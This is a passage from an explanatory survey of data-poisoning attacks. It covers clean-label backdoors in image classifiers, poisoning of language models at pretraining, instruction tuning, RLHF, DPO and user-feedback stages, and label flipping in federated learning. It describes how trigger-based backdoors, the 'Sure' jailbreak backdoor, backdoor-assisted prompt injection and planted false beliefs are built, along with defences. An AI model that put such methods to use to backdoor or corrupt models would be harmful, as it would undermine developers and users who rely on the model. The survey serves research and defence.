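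Under these conditions, a learner that fits all the data keeps a low overall error, but the attacker may still be able to make it misclassify almost any chosen input. For example, suppose every point between 0 and 1 is negative, and the learner predicts "positive" on the longest gap between training points. The attacker adds correctly labelled negative points to the other gaps until the gap around the test point is the longest. A learner that predicts "positive" only on the shortest interval containing all the positive examples avoids this problem.

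For some families of rules, no learner is safe even when the attacker adds only correctly labelled points. Blum and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers in two or more dimensions. In their three-dimensional example, all the clean data lie on one circle and have positive labels. The attacker adds correctly labelled negative points on a second circle that touches the first at the test point. The learner can't tell which circle holds the clean data, and the two possibilities imply opposite labels for the test point, so the learner is wrong half the time. A gap between the classes makes learning possible, but the number of examples required grows exponentially with the dimension.

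Limiting the attacker to $t$ examples helps much more. About $dt/\varepsilon$ training examples are then enough to keep the attackable share below $\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of rules is. The method again splits the data, this time into $10t+1$ blocks, and takes a vote. For 20 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, that means 201 blocks of about 248 pictures. The bound is probably useless for modern image networks because they can memorise tens of thousands of arbitrary labels and so have a very large $d$.

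### When a clean-label backdoor must work

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, look for conditions that guarantee success for the attacker. They assume a network of fixed size and an attacker who adds the trigger to a random share $\alpha$ of the target class. With high probability, the error on clean pictures is then at most

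$$\frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times (\text{error on the poisoned training set}) + O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term also grows with the network's width and depth. For ten classes, 50,000 pictures, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a network 64 units wide and 32 layers deep, it comes to about 32 before constant factors, when an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem therefore describes what happens as the dataset grows and doesn't give a usable figure for CIFAR-10.

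Their bound on the attack's failure rate has three further conditions:

- A network trained on clean data no longer recognises target-class pictures once they contain the trigger.
- The trigger looks similar on pictures from different classes.
- The change that poisoning makes to the network's output is about the same for the trigger alone as for the trigger on a picture.

If all three conditions hold closely and the network fits the poisoned data well, the backdoor works on most pictures from other classes. The network has to rely on the trigger to recognise the altered deer, and it then responds to the trigger in the same way on trucks. The attacker can't check the third condition in advance because it concerns the victim's trained network. Yu and colleagues argue that a trigger that is very easy to separate from clean pictures should satisfy it.

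They built such a trigger by combining noise that hides the content with noise that is easy to learn. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 22% for the first kind of noise alone and 30% for the second. The conditions are sufficient but apparently not necessary, because the Narcissus attack also works even though its trigger violates the first condition by making deer easier for a clean network to recognise.

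## What does label control mean when training language models?

A language model generates text instead of choosing from a list of classes, and developers usually train it in several stages. Each stage has its own counterpart to a label, which a different group of people can write.

| Training stage | What the model learns from | Counterpart of the label | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Raw text, much of it from the web | The next piece of text | The author of the text |
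| Instruction tuning | Instructions with model responses | The response | A contractor or a dataset contributor |
| Preference training | Two answers to one prompt | Which answer is better | An annotator |
| User feedback | Ordinary conversations | Thumbs up or down | Any user |

### Pretraining has no separate label

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. For a document $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

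$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Every token is the label for the text before it and part of the input for predicting the tokens after it. Anyone who gets a document into the training data therefore controls both the inputs and the labels in that document. None of these labels can count as wrong, because training treats whichever token comes next in the document as the correct answer.

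Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many such documents a backdoor needs. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger word, then 400 to 900 random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text.

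The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but didn't work reliably at any size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. This fits the two-feature model of deer and trucks, in which clean pictures don't change the trigger weight.

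However, further training on clean text alone can slowly weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found this in a separate test, using a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training stages. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safety rules, than to plant gibberish.

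Anthropic also argues that the number of documents was never an attacker's main obstacle, because someone who can guarantee that one web page ends up in the training data can make that page longer. Getting access to the training data may not be a great obstacle either. Carlini and colleagues studied the timing of Wikipedia edits and estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Souly and colleagues estimate that this is about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

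### Wrong and correct responses in instruction tuning

In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on instructions paired with responses, and the response is the label. Some developers take instructions from customers and pay contractors to write the responses. In that case, a malicious customer controls only the inputs, and a malicious contractor controls only the labels. Someone who contributes a finished dataset controls both.

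In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues compared wrong and correct labels. They trained models on ten classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and used "James Bond" as the trigger. The dirty-label attacker took negative texts that mentioned James Bond and labelled them positive. The clean-label attacker used texts that really were positive. The researchers then tested the models on negative texts about James Bond from 13 tasks not in the training data.

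With 100 poisoned examples, the models misclassified 92.8% of these texts after the dirty-label attack and 55.6% after the clean-label attack. The clean-label rate rose to 71.6% with 200 correctly labelled examples and 77.6% with 400, still below the dirty-label rate with 100.

To choose the examples, Wan and colleagues imagined a simple model that adds up a weight for every phrase in the text. If the trigger phrase appears $x_T$ times and the model gives the text a probability $p$ of being positive, the label "positive" pulls the trigger's weight up by

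$$x_T\,(1-p).$$

This is the same rule as in the two-feature model, except that a text can contain the trigger several times. The best poisoned text therefore repeats the trigger and is one that the model scores as very negative. The clean-label attacker has to find positive texts that a surrogate model scores as negative. Many of the texts the search found were mislabelled, so the researchers removed those by hand, and the texts that remained were often lukewarm praise.

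Another defense tested was deleting the training examples with the highest loss. When the loss was computed with a model trained for two passes through the data, deleting 6.3% of the training set removed half of the dirty-label poison. With a model trained for six passes, which had already learned the backdoor, removing half would have required deleting 53.2%.

Text poses an extra problem for clean-label attackers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that it is hard to insert a trigger that fits the text without distorting its meaning. A patch in the corner of a photograph of a deer doesn't have this problem, because the photograph still shows a deer.

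### Harmless responses that plant a backdoor

Classification tasks have a short list of possible answers, but most instructions have many acceptable responses. Wan and colleagues also attacked tasks such as translation and summarising. Their most effective poisoned response repeated the trigger phrase. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) objected that such responses are easy to spot and studied ones that would pass manual inspection.

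More recent attacks use harmless responses. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the attacker pairs unsafe requests with the single word "Sure". Although the training data contains no harmful answers, the trained model complies with up to about 80% of unsafe requests that contain the trigger. The attack starts to work at around 50 poisoned examples. The model presumably already knows how to write the harmful answer and only has to learn not to refuse.

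The paper calls this a "benign-label" attack to distinguish it from a clean-label attack, in which the attacker keeps the original response. Here the attacker replaces it with a harmless one, so a filter that searches responses for dangerous content would find nothing. The label is still dirty in the sense that a developer who wants the model to refuse unsafe requests would consider "Sure" the wrong response.

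*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) goes further by using responses that are good answers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, hoping that the model will follow them instead of the user's. To make this work more often, the attacker poisons the instruction data with prompts that contain two harmless instructions, one of which sits between two copies of a trigger word. The response correctly follows the instruction between the triggers and ignores the other. Because the attacker's influence lies entirely in which instruction the response follows, an inspector who reads only the response would find a normal, helpful answer.

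An attacker who doesn't care whether the poisoned examples pass inspection can write openly harmful responses. Souly and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions only if a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

### One bit per comparison

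An attacker who chooses labels has far fewer options in preference training than when the label is a written response. A choice between two answers carries one bit of information, and a choice among ten image classes carries 3.3. A response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle carry about 1,660 bits, although most of those responses would be nonsense.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes two answers to a prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, by minimising

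$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The language model then writes new answers, and training adjusts it towards those that the reward model scores highly.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who works as an annotator, writing prompts and comparing the model's answers. The attacker asks for something harmful, adds the trigger "SUDO" and marks the more harmful answer as better. The attacker therefore controls the trigger and the label, but not the two answers. The aim is to train a model that obeys any harmful request containing the trigger.

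Collecting new annotations would have been expensive, so the researchers simulated the attack on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They added the trigger to some prompts and swapped their chosen and rejected answers. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 212 comparisons, a 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the safer answer only 42.5% of the time when the trigger was present, down from 73.3%. With 10% poisoned, this fell to 27.2%, close to the 26% expected if all its choices were reversed. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%.

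Passing the backdoor on to the language model took about ten times as much poisoned data. The backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. In this stage, the language model writes the answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker directly controls neither. The prompts with the trigger appear again only because the researchers assumed that the developer reuses the same prompts in both stages.

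Poisoning only 3% of the data was enough if the attacker targeted only prompts about murder. It also worked on all topics if the developer trained the language model for two passes instead of one, but less well than 5% with a single pass. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model trains on. The apparent conflict with the findings of Souly and colleagues may not be real, because a second pass only repeats the same poisoned prompts, and Rando and Tramèr didn't vary the amount of clean data while keeping the poison fixed.

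In HH-RLHF, the person who wrote a prompt also compared the answers to it. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving these jobs to two different people, so that no one person could both add a trigger and choose the label.

An attacker without control over prompts can still change a model's behaviour on a topic that already appears in the data. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes malicious training software that searches a customer's comparisons for hate speech and flips their labels. The flipping happens after the annotators have finished, so collecting more votes offers no protection. When the software flipped every comparison it had flagged, one small reward model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%.

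### A flip has a fixed effect on the gradient

An attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels needs to know which flips matter most. This is usually hard to predict because an example's effect on training depends on what the model has already learned. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) reports a simple exception.

They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Let $a$ and $a'$ be two answers to a prompt $s$, and let the label $o$ be $1$ if the annotator preferred $a$ and $-1$ if they preferred $a'$. With $\mu$ as the model before preference training and $\beta$ as a positive constant, the loss on this comparison is

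$$\ell = -\log \sigma(o z), \qquad z = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,/\,\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)\,/\,\mu(a' \mid s)}.$$

The result depends on a log-linear model, which gives each answer a fixed list of features $\psi(s,a)$ and assigns it the probability

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\psi(s,a)^\top \theta}}{\sum_b e^{\psi(s,b)^\top \theta}}.$$

Both answers have the same denominator, so it cancels out of $z$. If $\Delta\psi = \psi(s,a) - \psi(s,a')$ is the difference between their features, the gradient of $z$ is simply $\beta\,\Delta\psi$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

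$$-o\,\sigma(-oz)\,\beta\,\Delta\psi \;\text{ with the original label, and }\; o\,\sigma(oz)\,\beta\,\Delta\psi \;\text{ with the flipped one.}$$

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives

$$o\,\big[\sigma(oz) + \sigma(-oz)\big]\,\beta\,\Delta\psi = o\,\beta\,\Delta\psi,$$

because $\sigma(u) + \sigma(-u) = 1$ for every $u$. The parameters $\theta$ have dropped out. Flipping the label adds the same vector to the gradient at the beginning of training, at the end and at every point in between.

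The two-feature model has the same property. Before the model learns the backdoor, a patched truck pulls on the trigger weight by $-0.02$ if it is labeled "truck" and by $0.98$ if it is labeled "deer". Once the trigger weight reaches 3.89, the pulls are $-0.50$ and $0.50$. The difference between the two pulls is exactly 1 in both cases.

The attacker can use this to work backwards from the desired model. Training ends where the total gradient is zero, and a regularisation term ensures that there is only one such point. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at the parameters $\theta^\dagger$, where the clean data would give the gradient $g^\dagger$. The attacker then has to find a set $F$ of comparisons with

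$$\sum_{i \in F} o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i = -g^\dagger.$$

Unlike with FLIP, the label-only attack on image classifiers, there is no need to simulate the training run.

The equation also sets a minimum number of flips for an attack. If no feature list is longer than 1, each flip contributes a vector of length at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and $g^\dagger$ has length 10, the attacker needs at least 50. Some targets may be impossible to reach with any number of flips, since the attacker can combine only the vectors that the existing comparisons provide.

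Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general. Yang, Xu and Lai offer a slow method for small datasets and a fast greedy one. The greedy method repeatedly picks the comparison whose vector aligns best with what remains of $-g^\dagger$ and subtracts that vector, stopping when little remains or the budget runs out.

They tested both methods on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The target was the model that would result from flipping the labels on seven of the comparisons. Both methods found the same seven flips, the slow one in 0.69 seconds and the greedy one in about 0.0001 seconds. The attacked model's answer probabilities differed from the clean model's by 0.224 and from the target's by about 0.012. The greedy method also handled a larger test with ten flips among 401 comparisons, working best when the comparisons' vectors pointed in very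 different directions.

The researchers chose targets that were guaranteed to have a solution, so these tests show only that the algorithms can find one when it exists. The tests don't show how many flips it would take to make a chatbot dishonest or plant a backdoor in it. The attacker also has to know the whole dataset, the features and the training settings. Training a full network changes the features, which changes the effect of each flip. The fixed vector is therefore most relevant to developers who freeze the network and train only a final linear layer.

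### The cheapest set of flips

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) had already used a closely related property in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* to reduce the number of label flips in existing attacks. Their attacker is an annotator who can set preference labels but can't change the prompts or answers. The attacker starts with the flips from another attack and looks for a smaller set that produces the same reward model.

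Suppose the reward model computes a weighted sum of fixed features, with weights $w$. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, and let $q_i$ be the share of annotators who prefer the first answer. Training ends where

$$\sum_i \big(q_i - \sigma(w^\top d_i)\big)\, d_i = 0.$$

The labels affect this equation only through the total $\sum_i q_i d_i$, so any two sets of labels with the same total produce the same reward model. For instance, if the answers have a single feature, flipping two comparisons whose answers differ by 1 has the same effect as flipping one whose answers differ by 2.

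Let $q^O$ stand for the original labels and $q^A$ for those of the existing attack. The cheapest equivalent attack solves

$$\min_{q}\; \sum_i |q_i - q_i^O| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i d_i = \sum_i q_i^A d_i, \quad 0 \le q_i \le 1.$$

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly even for large datasets. It is easier than Yang, Xu and Lai's problem because the attacker may flip a fraction of a label. If only one annotator judges each comparison, the attacker has to round those fractions, and the two reward models no longer match exactly.

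Kusaka and colleagues applied their method to an attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a language model write longer answers. They trained the full models with DPO, although the theory assumes fixed features.

| Dataset | Model | Reduction in flips | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase in answer length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
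| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The largest reduction in flips, 30%, came with the attack losing half its effect. Simply leaving out 30% of the flips would presumably weaken the attack too, so this result is less impressive than it first looks. HH-RLHF has 160,800 comparisons, so flipping 5% of them means about 8,000 flips, and a 30% reduction still leaves roughly 5,600.

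The method needs redundant data. It saved nothing on a third dataset, with 3,820 comparisons, because the models had more features than there were training comparisons. In tests on artificial data, savings appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features, which would be over 15,000 comparisons for Phi-3.5-mini, with its 3,072 features. A single annotator is unlikely to judge that many. Kusaka and colleagues also assume that the attacker can see the labelled dataset and knows the structure of the reward model. An annotation company or an intruder in its database fits these assumptions better.

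### Poisoning through user ratings

Many chatbots let users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and some developers train on those ratings. A user can write any prompt and give any rating but can't write the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that users can easily get around this limit by telling the model what to write.

In the main example, the attacker wants a model to believe in an invented animal called a wag. The prompt tells the model to flip a coin and reply either that the wag lives in the African jungle or that no such species exists. The attacker gives a thumbs up whenever the model gives the false answer. The model has to give that answer sometimes, so that the attacker has something to reward, but not always, because it would then have little left to learn from the rating. With such prompts, GPT-5 produced the attacker's text 43% of the time,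 and two smaller models did so 47% and 68% of the time.

The researchers then trained one of the smaller models, Zephyr-7B, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned. They also tested an attacker who had access to the training data and could write the false answers directly. The table shows how often the model chose the false statement about the animal in a multiple-choice test.

| What the attacker controls | False statement chosen |
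|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Rating and a coin-flip prompt | 51% |
| Rating and a coin-flip prompt that ends with the real question | 65% |
| Question, answer and rating | 97% |

The attacker's success rate was therefore 32 to 46 percentage points lower without control over the answer. The gap was much larger when the model had to answer in its own words. The attacker with access to the data succeeded 93% of the time, whereas the ordinary user had almost no effect with the same number of ratings. Even when the user poisoned 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings, only 16% of the model's answers contained the false claim.

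Poisoned ratings worked better when they favoured something the model could already do. In one test, the attacker rewarded code that skips checking a website's security certificate, and after training the model wrote such code in 60% of its solutions. The attack also worked with false financial news. In multiple-choice tests, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the share of times the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%.

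These figures come from KTO, a training method designed for single ratings. With DPO, the effect for the invented animal was only about 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. They used open models and simulated ratings, so a commercial developer's filters might stop the attack. None of these attacks uses a trigger, so the false claim or insecure code can appear whenever someone asks about the subject.

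Some users already reward bad behaviour without intending to poison a model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user got around a chatbot's safety rules and then praised the result. Other systems record a score instead of a thumbs up or down. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that malicious users could push reward models trained on such scores towards particular political groups or unscientific views.

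### When is a free-text answer wrong?

An image label that looks correct to an inspector is usually the label an honest annotator would have chosen. A clean-label attack therefore passes inspection and survives relabelling, while a dirty-label attack does neither. The same distinction applies to text classification. If honest annotators relabelled Wan and colleagues' poisoned examples, they would correct the hostile texts labelled positive and leave the friendly ones unchanged.

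For free text, the two tests can give different results. An inspector might accept "Sure" as a reply to an unsafe request, a good answer to the wrong instruction, or working code that lacks a security check. An honest contractor who saw only the prompt would probably refuse the request, answer the user's actual question, or include the check. Relabelling would therefore remove these responses, as it does dirty-label poison, even though they can pass inspection like clean-label poison.

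Relabelling is less decisive for preference labels, because honest annotators often disagree about which answer is better. If they are evenly split on a comparison, a malicious vote looks like an honest one. In pretraining, relabelling isn't possible because the only label is the text, so the developer can only keep or delete a document.

Relabelling is also far more expensive when the label is a response, because someone has to write a new response rather than spend a few seconds checking an image label. A developer who paid for new responses to every contributed instruction would remove the "Sure" examples and the answers to the wrong question, but would still be vulnerable to attackers who only need to choose the inputs.

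## How much weaker is a federated client that can only flip labels?

In federated learning, many phones, hospitals or banks train one model together while keeping their data to themselves. Google uses it for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk. The participants are the clients, and a central server coordinates them. Each round of training has four steps:

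1. The server sends the current model, with parameters $\theta$, to $n$ clients.
2. Client $i$ trains the model on its own data and arrives at parameters $\theta_i$.
3. The client returns its update, $u_i = \theta_i - \theta$.
4. The server combines the updates with a formula called the aggregation rule and adds the result to $\theta$.

The simplest aggregation rule is the average.

The server never sees the clients' data, so it can't check any labels. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a malicious client therefore doesn't need clean-label poison. Most malicious clients could alter their inputs too, but some control only labels. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of email users who mark spam as "non-spam" to mislead a spam filter. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient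 Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds the examples of tampered annotation tools and employees who can edit label fields but not sensor data.

Research on these clients mostly asks how much accuracy they can destroy, not whether they can plant a backdoor.

### What each client can send

A client that follows the protocol can send only the update its training produces. In logistic regression, an example contributes the gradient $(p-y)\,x$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability, so the label $y$ affects only the factor multiplying the input $x$.

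| What the client controls | Updates it can send |
|---|---|
| Labels | Those its real inputs produce with some choice of labels |
| Inputs and labels | Those any valid inputs produce with any labels |
| The update itself | Any vector |

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi draw these as nested sets because a client with more control can send everything a client with less control can.

The two-feature model of deer and trucks shows how different the sets are. Suppose the content weight is 3.89, the trigger weight is 0, and 50 clients take part in a round. A client with only clean pictures can't move the trigger weight by changing labels. If the client can also paste patches, each patched picture pulls on the trigger weight with a strength of at most 0.98. A client that writes its own update can enter 195 for the trigger weight. The server divides this by 50 to get 3.9, and the backdoor is in place after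 one round.

A client that controls its inputs may still be almost as powerful as one that writes its own updates. If $x$ can be anything, the client can point $(p-y)\,x$ in any direction, but can't always make it arbitrarily long. Farhadkhani, Hoang and Villemaud (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that the two kinds of attack are equivalent under certain conditions. According to El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, the result so far covers only convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, work backwards from a malicious gradient to data that would produce it. That approach requires control of the inputs, so it doesn't help a client that can change only labels.

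### Relabelling dogs as cats

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) tested the simplest kind of label flipping. CIFAR-10 was divided evenly among 50 clients, five of which took part in each of 200 rounds. The malicious clients relabelled all their dog images as cats and trained as instructed. This attack requires no expertise and no tampering with the training software.

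Without an attack, the model recognised about 69% of dogs. That figure fell by 3 percentage points when 4% of the clients were malicious, by 8 points at 10%, by 25 points at 20% and by 50 points at 30%. At 40%, the model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because dogs make up a tenth of the test pictures and the model presumably recognised more of the real cats.

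A small minority of malicious clients probably does so little damage because honest labels on similar pictures outnumber the false ones, as they did with the colluding crowdworkers. In the two-feature model, if 10% of the clients reverse every label, the model gives the right answer a probability of 90% instead of 98%, but its answer doesn't change until half the clients are malicious.

The real network failed sooner, perhaps partly because few clients took part in each round. With 20 malicious clients among 50, a random group of five has a malicious majority about 31% of the time. Tolpegin and colleagues found that the last few rounds mattered most. When 10% of the clients were malicious, the model recognised 57.5% of dogs if at least one malicious client took part in the final round and 73.1% if none did. If the malicious clients stopped after round 75, the model recovered.

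Choosing two classes that the model already confuses didn't reliably help the attacker. The clean model misclassified 200 test dogs as cats but only 16 aeroplanes as birds, yet flipping "aeroplane" to "bird" often did more damage than flipping "dog" to "cat".

### Crafted updates and robust rules

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, studied clients that choose their model updates directly. Their attack estimates which way honest training would move each parameter and pushes it the other way, as far as the aggregation rule allows.

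Plain averaging sets no limit. If the other clients' updates add up to $H$ and the attacker wants the average to be $v$, it sends $nv - H$. A single client can therefore destroy the model, as Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Cronus*, note. Researchers have designed other rules to prevent this:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter.
- The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
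- Krum uses the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours.
- Norm-bounding shrinks every update that exceeds a certain length, then averages.

If three honest clients send 1, 2 and 3 for some parameter and an attacker sends 1,000, the average is 251.5. The median and the trimmed mean that drops one value at each end are both 2.5.

Fang and colleagues showed that a client can still do damage under such rules by sending harmful updates that are not extreme. They adapted two defences from research on data poisoning. One worked in some cases, but neither was good enough in others.

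Chang and colleagues limit what clients can send. Clients share their models' predictions on a public set of unlabelled pictures instead of their parameters, and each client then trains on the combined predictions. A malicious client can do no more than send wrong predictions for those pictures, much like a dishonest annotator. The strongest attack they tried lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.1 points. However, the system needs suitable public data, and it can lose a lot of accuracy when clients have very different data.

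### How many clients can an attacker control?

Many studies of robust rules assume that a fifth or more of the clients are malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) objects that an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to make up a quarter of the clients for an app like Gboard, which has about a billion installations.

They argue that the share of clients an attacker can realistically compromise depends on the attack. To choose the updates that devices send, an attacker has to break into each device, avoid detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. They estimate that this limits the attacker to about 0.01% of clients. An attacker who only feeds bad data to the app doesn't need to break into anything and might reach 0.1%. So an attacker who can only flip labels has a weaker attack but perhaps ten times as many clients.

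The next table shows the accuracy they report under plain averaging at these shares. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Flipped labels, 0.1% of clients | Crafted updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

On these figures, crafted updates do more damage than flipped labels, even with a tenth as many clients. But elsewhere in the same paper, the FEMNIST losses are about 5 points for flipped labels and 2 for crafted updates. This reverses the order, so the comparison for that dataset isn't reliable.

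Both attacks have so little effect mainly because the server picks only a few clients each round. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients malicious, about 0.5% of rounds include a malicious client, so the first one takes about 200 rounds on average to appear. If 0.1% of clients are malicious, about 5% of rounds include one.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also measure damage in a way that favours the defender. They compare the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. Under plain averaging, their crafted updates are so large that a single one stops all further learning, but a model that trained well for 200 rounds before that would still be scored on its best round. This is fair if the server keeps a copy of its best model and detects when accuracy collapses, but otherwise the final model could be worthless.

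The label flippers in these tests also had advantages that an ordinary label flipper would lack. Each malicious client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 flipped examples, because training on more of them makes an update longer and more harmful. An average honest client had between 20 and 50 examples. Some of the extra examples were noisy copies of real inputs, so the attackers did more than change labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest capping the amount of data each client can use.

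With a robust rule, none of the attacks lowered accuracy by more than about 1 point at the realistic shares. Norm-bounding, which needs the least computation of these rules, worked about as well as more elaborate ones. In federated learning between organisations, which involves at most about 100 clients, the server instead uses all of them in every round. Data poisoning had no effect there, even under plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider crafted updates unlikely in this setting because an attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital and maintain access.

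### Why averaging can beat the robust rules

A robust rule limits the damage from extreme updates, but it also discards updates from some honest clients whose data are unusual. If the attackers can only flip labels, the harm from losing those updates may outweigh the protection.

Peng and colleagues start from the limit on how much a false label can disturb a gradient. In softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, an example with input $x$ contributes $(p_c - y_c)\,x$ to the gradient for class $c$, where $p_c$ is the model's probability for that class and $y_c$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. The absolute values of $p_c - y_c$ sum to at most 2 over all classes, so the length of the whole gradient is at most $2\|x\|$, whatever the label.

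Their comparison has four ingredients:

- $\delta$ is the share of clients with poisoned labels.
- $A$ is the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the average honest gradient.
- $\xi$ is the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and that same average, which measures how much the clients' data vary.
- $\rho$ describes the aggregation rule, whose output lies within $\rho\xi$ of the honest average.

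For plain averaging, let $h$ be the average honest gradient and $q$ the average poisoned one. The server computes $(1-\delta)h + \delta q$, which misses the honest average by

$$\|(1-\delta)h + \delta q - h\| = \delta\,\|q - h\| \le \delta A.$$

Averaging therefore has an error of at most $\delta A$ in each round, and a robust rule has an error of at most $\rho\xi$. Peng and colleagues show that these errors persist however long training lasts. In successful training, the average squared length of the honest gradient would approach zero. Here it is at most a constant times $\delta^2 A^2$ for averaging and a constant times $\rho^2 \xi^2$ for a robust rule, plus terms that shrink over time.

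No rule can make $\rho$ arbitrarily small, because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. If at most a third of the clients are poisoned, $\rho$ must be at least $\delta/(1-2\delta)$. With a tenth poisoned, this minimum is 0.125, so averaging has a better guarantee than any robust rule as long as $A$ is less than 1.25 times $\xi$. For the trimmed mean with nine honest clients and one poisoned, the proven value of $\rho$ is 1.125, so averaging has the better guarantee unless $A$ is more than 11 times $\xi$.

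Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error, since a better guarantee doesn't by itself mean a smaller error. They show that no method that treats all clients alike can guarantee an error below a constant times $\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)$. When $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, averaging matches this bound up to a constant factor.

The two distances become similar when clients have very different data. If each client has pictures of only one digit, the honest client with all the sevens sends an update that looks as unusual as a malicious client's. A rule that discards unusual updates may then discard everything the model could have learned about sevens.

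Peng and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ten clients, one of which relabeled each digit $b$ as $9-b$. The table compares averaging with three other rules. FABA repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average. LFighter sorts the gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser one, on the assumption that label flippers produce similar gradients.

| Clients' data | Labels flipped by the poisoned client | Averaging | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
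|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | None | 94.4% | 94.3% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| Similar | All | 94.2% | 93.7% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Different | None | 94.1% | 91.3% | 94.0% | 91.7% |
| Different | All | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Very different | None | 94.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
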